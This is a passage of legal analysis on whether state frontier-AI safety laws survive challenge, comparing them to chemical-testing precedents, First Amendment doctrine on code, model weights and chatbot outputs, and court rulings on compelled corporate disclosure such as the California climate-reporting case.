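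Stevens gave two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors that were 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. Those chances differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. He said that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could act without scientific certainty.

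OSHA might have been able to meet this standard. An industry witness had estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For someone who spends 45 years in the industry, that works out to:

2 ÷ 30,000 ÷ 6 × 45 = 1/2,000

That is only half the risk in Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example. But OSHA had rejected the estimate and never made its own finding on the size of the risk.

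Stevens's examples would be hard to apply to AI because they measure the danger to one exposed person, not the chance of a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 50 people, and that anyone in a country of 330 million could be a victim. Each person's risk of dying would be about 1 in 6.6 billion, which is smaller than the chlorinated-water risk that Stevens dismissed. Yet many people would want someone to investigate a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an attack.

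In the Benzene case, the plurality interpreted one statute to require the government to find a significant risk before regulating. A developer might cite the case for a general principle, but Stevens pointed out that for some toxic substances Congress had required companies to prove that their product was safe. If Congress can do that, the Constitution does not always require the government to prove danger first.

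Stevens also had a constitutional reason for rejecting OSHA's reading, which he feared would give the agency such open-ended power over industry that Congress might have unconstitutionally delegated its lawmaking power. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, would have struck down part of the statute for that reason. But that objection concerns agencies with too much discretion, and the legislatures that passed the AI laws chose the thresholds and duties themselves. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. In any case, the federal doctrine restrains Congress, while state constitutions have their own rules on delegation.

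One passage of the plurality opinion supports duties to gather information. Stevens wrote that if OSHA had properly set a limit of, say, 5 parts per million, it could still have required monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, to learn whether the limit was too high. He would have let the agency collect evidence about exposures it had not shown to be dangerous, but only to check a standard it had already justified.

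### Testing chemicals before regulating them

The closest parallel to the AI laws is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make companies pay to test their own chemicals. The original act let EPA restrict a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk of injury. To order testing, EPA had to find only that the chemical "may present" such a risk, that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap.

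The difference between those two phrases was central to the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use up in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Animal studies suggested that it might damage the liver and cause fetal malformations, and chemicals with a similar structure had caused cancer in animals. About 400 workers handled at least 20 million pounds of it a year, and EPA inferred that some of them would occasionally spill it on their skin. The industry commissioned a survey of glove use to rebut that inference. EPA criticized the survey's methods and ordered three sets of animal tests, with the last results due within 18 months.

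Chief Judge Patricia Wald rejected the manufacturers' argument that EPA first had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. She held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that level to create an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer exposure from how factories used the chemical, and even a single exposure might be enough if one dose could do harm.

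Wald relied partly on a 1976 House committee report, which explained why Congress could not sensibly require proof of danger before testing. Such a rule would let EPA order tests only when it no longer needed them, because if EPA already knew that a chemical presented an unreasonable risk, it should regulate the chemical instead.

This is also the best argument for making AI developers assess their models before anyone has found them dangerous. Outsiders can test a released model to some extent, but they can't easily examine one that a company uses only internally, and the company knows most about its own safeguards. If a state had to prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon before it could ask the developer to check, it would often have to wait for a leak, a whistleblower or an attack.

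The argument could justify testing almost anything, so Congress set a minimum standard of evidence. The committee ruled out "mere conjecture or speculation", and the D.C. Circuit read the act to require real facts behind EPA's suspicion. Earlier that year, another appeals court had taken the same approach to a group of fluorine compounds. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the judges upheld a testing rule because EPA had a basis for concern, though not enough evidence to regulate. They also warned, as the D.C. Circuit noted, that EPA could not order tests out of "little more than scientific curiosity". Under this provision, EPA therefore needed more than the speculation that *Beach* allows a legislature.

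Wald's decision has lost some of its authority. She upheld EPA's reading because it was reasonable, applying a doctrine called *Chevron* deference that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A judge today would have to decide independently what "may present" means, but would probably reach the same answer because the contrast between the two phrases is in the statute itself.

Congress has also made testing easier to require. In 2016 it passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which kept the "may present" route. The act also lets EPA order a company to develop information it needs for certain purposes, such as evaluating a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must still explain why it needs the information.

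### Duties triggered by size

The AI laws go further than the "may present" rule. They apply based on computing power and revenue, so no agency has to suspect a danger first.

Chemical law has a precedent for imposing duties without a finding of danger. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act gave EPA a separate basis for requiring tests of chemicals that companies made in large quantities and that reached the environment or people on a large scale. EPA used it for cumene, an industrial chemical. Judge Garwood explained for the Fifth Circuit in 1990 that EPA did not have to find that cumene might present an unreasonable risk, and had not done so. The court generally upheld the testing rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). It accepted EPA's estimate of how much cumene escaped into the air but rejected its finding that cumene would also be released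 into water.

The cumene example is closer to the AI laws than the 2-ethylhexanoic acid example, because scale is also the trigger there. But air emissions directly measure how much of a chemical people might encounter. Computing power is a less direct measure of danger, because the amount used to make a model does not establish what the finished model can do or how many people will use it.

A state has a good reply to the complaint that no agency made even a preliminary finding. Congress used the phrase "may present" to limit EPA, which might otherwise have ordered expensive tests on a hunch. A legislature that decides for itself who must test does not need such a limit. Under *Lee Optical* and *Beach*, it can choose a numerical trigger without holding a hearing or compiling evidence, provided that the law regulates conduct. California's legislature did find that "there is concern" about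 what advanced AI systems could do. That is close to the language of the House committee, which wanted EPA to focus on chemicals for which there was "a basis for concern".

Still, the comparison with chemicals is weaker than it looks, because EPA had to defend its concern about a particular substance with evidence in court. The manufacturers could have avoided the tests by showing that nobody touched the chemical. But a developer whose model is above the AI threshold has to do the assessment even if the model is harmless, though it can then report that it found no catastrophic risk. Whether due process entitles the developer to a hearing is a separate question.

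EPA also specified which tests to run and how, including the 90-day length of one of the animal studies. The AI laws leave the methods to each developer, which makes the duty less intrusive but the results harder to compare. EPA could also use the test data to decide whether to restrict the chemical, while none of the three AI statutes gives an agency the power to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer could argue that the state is making it gather evidence for a decision that no official can make. The state could answer that the legislature may want the evidence before deciding whether to create such a power, and *Beach* lets lawmakers deal with a problem in stages.

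The chemical companies also sent their results to a regulator, and the D.C. Circuit interpreted the statute without deciding whether the First Amendment allowed it. In the AI laws, the requirement closest to this is the confidential summary of risks from internal use that large developers send to a state office. A transparency report goes to the public, so a state that wants to defend it as ordinary safety regulation will have to explain why requiring developers to publish it does not compel speech.

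## Is building or releasing an AI model protected speech?

A developer may have a First Amendment objection even to duties that don't require it to publish anything. If training or releasing a model is expression, a state that requires the developer to test the model first is burdening expression. A court might then apply intermediate or strict scrutiny instead of lenient rational-basis review. The leading cases don't settle whether training or release is speech. Courts have protected some computer code, but they have usually let the government regulate what the code does, and a duty to test would probably be upheld under that approach.

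Four things might count as speech, and a court could protect one of them and not the others. The first is source code, the human-readable program that engineers write to train and run a model. The second is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The third is the model's outputs, such as an essay or a computer program. The fourth is the developer's choice of training data, instructions and filters, which shape those outputs.

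### Source code

The code cases began with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to share an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission, which it refused for both the source code and a paper describing the method (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

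In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts still cite it.

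In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A professor had challenged export rules on encryption because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

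*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a state. The defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other in code, but it upheld the federal law against distributing the program. That law applied because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a disc, and the court held that this ability was not speech.

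In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. A Texas company had distributed files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because writing a score can't by itself make a machine perform a task. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob one.

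Under her approach, a court must look at what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain these things, and it had declined a chance to add the missing facts. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the gun files were speech.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only if there is further evidence that the code is expressive. In September the Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A broad ruling for Defense Distributed would help AI developers considerably.

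### Model weights

Rozenshtein argues that releasing weights is usually not speech, even if releasing source code is. Someone who knows a little of the programming language Python can read and understand a short program. But even a skilled engineer sees a model's weights as only a very long list of numbers, and has to run the model or analyze it with sophisticated tools to learn anything. People mainly use the weights to make a computer produce outputs.

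He considers the objection that weights are a kind of scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect even if nobody can read it unaided. He replies that people use weights more to operate a machine than to describe the world.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, is more protective of open models. It told the federal government that the First Amendment might require any measures on these models to be tailored (CDT, 2024). Rozenshtein was responding to a related joint comment, led by CDT and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on model weights could hinder scientific dialogue.

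*Corley* gives some support to the argument that releasing an open model is protected speech. Krause reads the case as presuming that the First Amendment protects both source and object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another, though Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided treating object code as protected expression. A researcher who shares weights so that colleagues can study how a model works could claim similar protection, but a company that offers the same weights to millions of customers as a product would have a weaker claim.

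Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, though most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win.

A developer that keeps its weights secret seems to have the weakest claim to speech protection, because it isn't communicating them to anyone. Several duties in the frontier laws also apply to such a developer, including the duty to assess risks from internal use.

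### A model's outputs

An AI model's outputs look much more like speech than building or releasing the model does. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide. The company compared its AI characters to characters in video games, whose content the First Amendment protects. On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida denied the company's request to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

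Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes her reasoning as contrary to "law and logic".

Her ruling was narrower than that criticism might suggest. According to MTSU's Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled without a definitive answer.

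The same dispute has come up in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

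Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because no one communicates through them. In his view, the developer isn't trying to say anything through a chatbot's answers, and the answers aren't the user's speech or the model's either. According to a comparison of these positions in Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach the same conclusion on different grounds, emphasizing that no human knows the content of a model's output as the model produces it.

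Salib worries about how speech protection would affect safety law, arguing that rules against dangers like AI-assisted bioterrorism must, for technical reasons, limit what models are allowed to "say". If each answer were protected speech, a law requiring models to refuse certain questions would restrict speech based on its content and would probably face strict scrutiny.

Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to protect outputs. They agree that today's programs have no constitutional rights but think a program's creators may have them. They put more weight on users' rights to listen to what a chatbot produces and to speak with its help. The right to listen is probably the best answer to Salib, because a reader can have an interest in receiving information even if no human wrote it. EFF, a digital-rights group, is concerned that if outputs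 had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration.

In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts decide whether an AI system qualifies for speech protection based on evidence about that system, such as how much of its training data came from humans and how much users' prompts shape its output. Under this approach, current chatbots would probably qualify, but a more independent system might not.

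A duty to assess a model interferes little with users' rights. Users can still ask the model anything the developer allows, although they may have to wait longer for its release. A rule requiring the developer to remove certain answers would interfere with their rights much more.

### The developer's choices

Eugene Volokh, who co-wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, also makes an argument based on developers' own rights. In Lawfare in 2024, he compared an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher sets an editorial direction by hiring reporters and creating procedures, while an AI company does it by selecting training data and fine-tuning the model. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free-speech group FIRE, adds two more ways an AI company does this, through the standing instructions it gives its model and the filters it puts on the answers.

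The main precedent for this view is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies removed or ranked posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. The majority left open whether the same applies to a feed that only follows what users seem to want.

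Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but, in a separate opinion, doubted that a company always makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI. *The Listener’s First Amendment* reports that Conway relied on that passage in *Garcia*. The paper argues that courts should pay more attention to listeners.

On June 9, 2026, a California judge refused to overturn a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge read *Moody* narrowly, reasoning that it did not address liability for a platform's design features, as opposed to its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot, because changing a model's design often changes what it says.

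Some of the choices developers make resemble editing. A company that trains its model to be skeptical of conspiracy theories has taken a position on what people should read, and a law that reversed that choice would raise a serious First Amendment problem. The AI company xAI has made this kind of claim against Colorado, accusing the state of compelling changes to its chatbot Grok.

However, a dangerous ability is usually a poor example of editorial choice. Developers test for such abilities partly because a model may have learned to do things they never intended. A company that doesn't know whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent can hardly claim to be expressing a view by including that ability.

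### Applying the *O'Brien* test

When a law restricts conduct that is partly expressive, courts often use a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft. Under its test, the government must show that:

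1. it has the constitutional power to make the rule;
2. the rule furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression; and
4. the rule restricts expression no more than is essential to that interest.

Suppose a state went further than current laws and required large developers to test each new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. To comply, a developer might turn off the model's safeguards, ask it how to grow and spread a pathogen, and have biologists compare the answers with what a beginner could find online.

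The state would easily satisfy the first requirement because states have a general power to protect public safety. Preventing mass deaths is plainly an important interest, though a court might want evidence that the test would help prevent them.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The state would rely on *Corley* and argue that its concern is what the model can do, not any opinion the model expresses. This argument works well for cyberattacks and loss of control, where the model may cause harm without persuading or informing anyone. FIRE, which favors broad protection for AI outputs, accepts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that an AI agent's actions may not raise the same First Amendment questions as the information a chatbot provides.

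Biological weapons are a harder case because the danger comes from someone reading and understanding the answer. A developer could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on training terrorist groups but applied a more demanding standard than *O'Brien* because the plaintiffs' conduct consisted of communicating a message. The developer could add that the frontier laws exclude information people can easily get elsewhere, which suggests the legislatures were thinking about the content of the answers.

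The state's best reply is that a required test does not suppress any speech. The developer tests its model in private and may then release it without changing any of its answers. This also helps the state meet the fourth requirement, because courts do not read it as demanding the least restrictive rule possible. A testing duty that takes a few weeks would probably pass. The burden on expression would be much greater if the state could delay release indefinitely or demand changes before approving a model.

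A developer could also challenge the size thresholds in these laws. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. The state exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, so only the largest papers paid. The frontier laws similarly place their heaviest duties on a few rich companies. But Minnesota had no good reason to treat newspapers differently from other businesses, while a state can argue that frontier models pose dangers that ordinary software does not.

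### If models are speech, and if they are not

If building and releasing a model is not speech, the duties to test it, secure its weights and follow a safety framework are ordinary business regulation, and the state could almost certainly defend them under rational-basis review.

If building or releasing a model is speech, the safety duties would probably survive under *O'Brien* as long as they concern what a model can do and leave the developer free to decide what it outputs. A rule that banned particular answers would be much more likely to be struck down. Salib's argument therefore matters more for stricter laws that states might pass later than for the three already enacted. Whether or not building or releasing a model is speech, the duty to publish a safety report could be challenged as compelled speech.

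## When may a company be made to describe its own risks?

A state can usually make a company publish facts about its own products and operations, but it has much more trouble making a company publish predictions or opinions on a contested subject. Courts have drawn this line, not always consistently, in cases about lawyers' advertisements, social media, drug prices and greenhouse gases. How strictly they reviewed each law depended on the kind of speech it required.

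The closest precedent for the frontier AI laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided on November 9, 2026. The court let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations, but found that the state probably could not require them to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges would have gone further against the state.

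### *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*

In 1982 Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran newspaper advertisements seeking clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly because he did not mention that they might still owe the costs of the lawsuit, such as court fees. Few readers would know that legal fees and costs are different.

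The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline in 1985. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to customers, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact from them. Ohio could therefore make Zauderer add the missing information, which was "purely factual and uncontroversial". *Zauderer* review comes from this ruling, although the Court spoke only of requirements meant to prevent deception.

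The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices, held that *Zauderer* review did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed clinics to post a notice saying they had no license. The Court rejected that requirement even assuming that *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice was too burdensome.

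Thomas added that he was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". A state defending a safety-report requirement would quote that line, but a company could reply that a new kind of report has not been "long considered permissible".

Neither case involved a company writing a long analysis of itself. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In closer cases, courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A report required by law is not an advertisement, and the company's main motive for writing it may be to avoid a fine. The Ninth Circuit has decided four times since August 2024 whether such a report can still count as commercial speech.

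### Content moderation

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to send the attorney general a report twice a year, for publication. Part of the report covered hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined each category, include any definition, and report how many posts it had flagged or acted on. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued, but a trial judge refused to block the law.

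The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. California had argued that the report was only a transparency measure about a commercial product. Smith replied that it mattered what the company had to disclose. He accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but said its opinions about them and reasons for them were "different in character and kind", according to an extract on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

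The state had also chosen the categories. According to AEI, a think tank, Smith objected that a company would have to describe its practices "in language prescribed by the State" and so would implicitly give an opinion on whether controversial kinds of speech deserved moderation. California also could not rely on companies having already written their views into their policies. The court answered that writing a belief into a content moderation policy does not by itself turn that belief into commercial speech, in a passage law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*.

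The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California probably could not satisfy. Smith suggested that the state could have asked only for facts, such as whether a company moderated certain categories, without making it define them, or a sample of removed posts, without the reasons for removing them. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce these parts of the law.

The law also required companies to report numbers, but even a count of hateful posts depends on a disputed judgment about what hate speech is.

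### Risks to children

The second case is closer to AI because the law required companies to assess risks. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022, covered businesses whose online services children were likely to use. Before launching a service, a business had to write a report on the risks to children from how it handled their data, including whether the service's design could expose them to harmful or "potentially harmful" content. It then had to make a timed plan to reduce those risks before any child could use the service. The attorney general could demand the report but had to keep it confidential.

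Smith, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), held that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment. The same three Ninth Circuit judges heard this case and *X Corp.* on the same day in July 2024. Smith applied strict scrutiny because the duty made a company give the state its opinion on what might harm children, and because the state was using it, together with the duty to plan, to recruit companies to censor lawful material on its behalf. California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws.

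Smith was not persuaded that confidentiality removed the problem, since the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government. Keeping reports out of public view therefore may not protect a state from a speech challenge.

But he also wrote that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and disclose them to the government might be acceptable. California's law was a problem because it made companies assess the risk that children would encounter speech the state disliked. A report on whether a service leaks children's home addresses would not raise that problem. *NetChoice* therefore does not establish that every compulsory risk assessment is subject to strict scrutiny, and a company that cites it has to explain why its own assessment resembles a judgment about lawful speech.

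The court left the rest of the Act for the trial judge to reconsider. In March 2025 she blocked all of it while the lawsuit continued, and California appealed again.

### Drug prices

States did better with drug prices. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report to the state when they sharply raise a drug's price or introduce an expensive new drug. For a price increase, a company must report its revenue and profit from the drug, what it spent on making and marketing it, and the factors that contributed to the increase. The state publishes this information, except for some trade secrets.

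The industry's trade group, PhRMA, persuaded a trial judge that the reports were unconstitutional compelled speech. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025). The court treated the reports as commercial speech and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny.

The result shows that a disclosure can be commercial speech without being an advertisement. Oregon's reports go to a state agency, but they concern a company's own product and what people pay for it. The duty to list the factors behind a price increase is also a small exception to any rule that a state can demand only numbers. Critics may well dispute a company's claim that research costs caused the increase, but the company is explaining its own past decision, which is easier than forecasting what might happen to it in 20 years.

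### Climate reports in *Sanchez*

California's governor signed two climate disclosure laws, Senate Bills (SB) 253 and 261, in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Both laws apply to companies based on their size, as the frontier AI laws do, and neither requires a finding that a particular company has done harm.

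The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, objecting in a court filing to having to express "the State's preferred views on climate change" (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*). Judge Otis Wright of Los Angeles refused to block either law because he thought both regulated commercial speech. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead.

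At oral argument in January 2026, the judges spent less time on climate policy than on the difference between standardized data and a narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion relies on that difference and treats three kinds of disclosure separately.

**A company's own emissions.** Scope 1 emissions come from sources that a company owns or directly controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. The Ninth Circuit majority held that reports on both are commercial speech because they give facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. It compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower future returns, according to WilmerHale's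 *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority also stressed that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* review applied. It accepted that California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting of this kind. The law therefore probably satisfied the test.

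California had also claimed an interest in preventing companies from misleading the public about their environmental records. Lawyers' accounts disagree about whether the court accepted that interest. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected it because the record did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. A summary in National Law Review lists it among the interests the court accepted. Morrison Foerster's account is probably more reliable on this point because it gives the court's reasons.

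Scope 3 covers the remaining emissions connected with a company's business, such as those from suppliers' factories and customers' use of its products. The majority held that reports on these emissions are not commercial speech because they mostly describe what independent third parties do, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers or estimate it from industry averages, and the majority thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty. It also thought the connection to investors' decisions was too remote, and California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

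The level of review affected how the majority treated state-generated estimates as an alternative to company reporting. The business groups had argued that California could estimate Scope 1 and 2 emissions itself instead of making companies report them. The majority rejected that argument under intermediate scrutiny, but when it applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 reporting, it counted state-generated estimates among the less burdensome alternatives.

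**Climate-related financial risks.** SB 261 required covered companies to describe the risks that climate change posed to their business and what they were doing about them. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the reports had to follow a framework from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group. The majority held that this information was not commercial speech, even though it concerned the company's own business and investors might well want it.

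According to Morrison Foerster, one reason was that the report required a company to predict how future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation might affect it. The company also had to make normative judgments about how climate change ought to influence its business model and strategy. It had to express these judgments on a politically contested subject within a framework that the state had chosen. The majority wrote that companies in effect had to "answer a speculative and contested policy question".

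A defender of SB 261 could reply that a financial risk is not a political opinion. Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* describes one answer to the business groups, which is that a company can report that climate change presents no material risk to its business even if it supports climate policy elsewhere. An insurer can likewise report that it expects more wildfire claims without taking a view on carbon taxes. The reply works best for physical damage of that kind, and less well when the company has to forecast what legislators will do and explain how it should respond.

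SB 261 probably failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary reports and had not shown that compulsory ones reduce emissions. The majority added that the state could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. The Constitution may make it easier for a state to order a company to cut its pollution than to order it to write about climate risk, because ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis.

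Since this was an appeal about a preliminary injunction, the court decided only who was likely to win. Wright must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in effect without the Scope 3 duty. The law has a clause meant to allow that, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If he decides it can't, companies may not have to report their own emissions either. The deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was November 23, 2026, unless the court extended it.

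### Judge Bennett's partial dissent

Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the panels in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, agreed that the court should block SB 261 and Scope 3 reporting, but he would have blocked the rest of SB 253 too. According to National Law Review's summary, he reasoned that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

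The objection has force, because investors might find almost anything useful. Some would like to know a chief executive's views on immigration, because those views could affect the company's reputation and its supply of workers. If usefulness to investors were enough, a state law requiring executives to publish their political views would face only intermediate scrutiny.

Nguyen's majority avoids that result by also requiring the information to be factual and about the company's own operations. It is less clear whether this is a principled definition of commercial speech or a sensible compromise. Bennett's approach is closer to the Supreme Court's usual definition, which covers speech that proposes a sale, because an emissions report does not propose one. However, his approach would put many reporting laws at risk if courts applied it broadly, and it is hard to reconcile with *Stolfi*, where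 the reports did not propose a sale either.

### Facts and judgments

*Sanchez* uses two easily confused distinctions: one between a company's own conduct and other people's, and one between facts and judgments. The requirement to report Scope 3 emissions failed because it covered other people's conduct, even though the reports consist of numbers. SB 261 concerned the company's own risks, but it failed because it required judgments about them.

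Consider three statements that a steelmaker might have to publish:

- "Our furnaces emitted 2 million tons of carbon dioxide last year."
- "We expect stricter climate laws to reduce our profits by 2035."
- "We should close our oldest furnaces because of climate change."

Under *Sanchez*, the state could probably require the first statement, which the company can calculate and an outsider can check. The second is a prediction on which honest experts might disagree, and the third is an opinion about what the company should do. A law requiring the second and third would probably face strict scrutiny, at least when the subject is as politically contested as climate change.

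The line between fact and judgment is less clear than these examples suggest. Companies seldom measure every ton of carbon dioxide; they usually multiply the fuel they burn by a standard factor, so even Scope 1 figures are partly estimates. Business disclosures also commonly include predictions. Federal rules have long required companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. If a prediction were enough to make a report noncommercial, those rules would be constitutionally doubtful too. It seems more likely that SB 261 failed because of the combination of prediction, normative judgment and political controversy, though it is unclear how much each one mattered.

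Two earlier Ninth Circuit cases about product warnings help test the distinction. *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) concerned a city rule that made cell phone retailers tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra while it was on might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the notice, because each sentence was literally true and the subject was not politically divisive. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought the sentences together gave the false impression that carrying a phone was unsafe. A separate ruling later ended the requirement because it conflicted with federal regulation, not because of the First Amendment.

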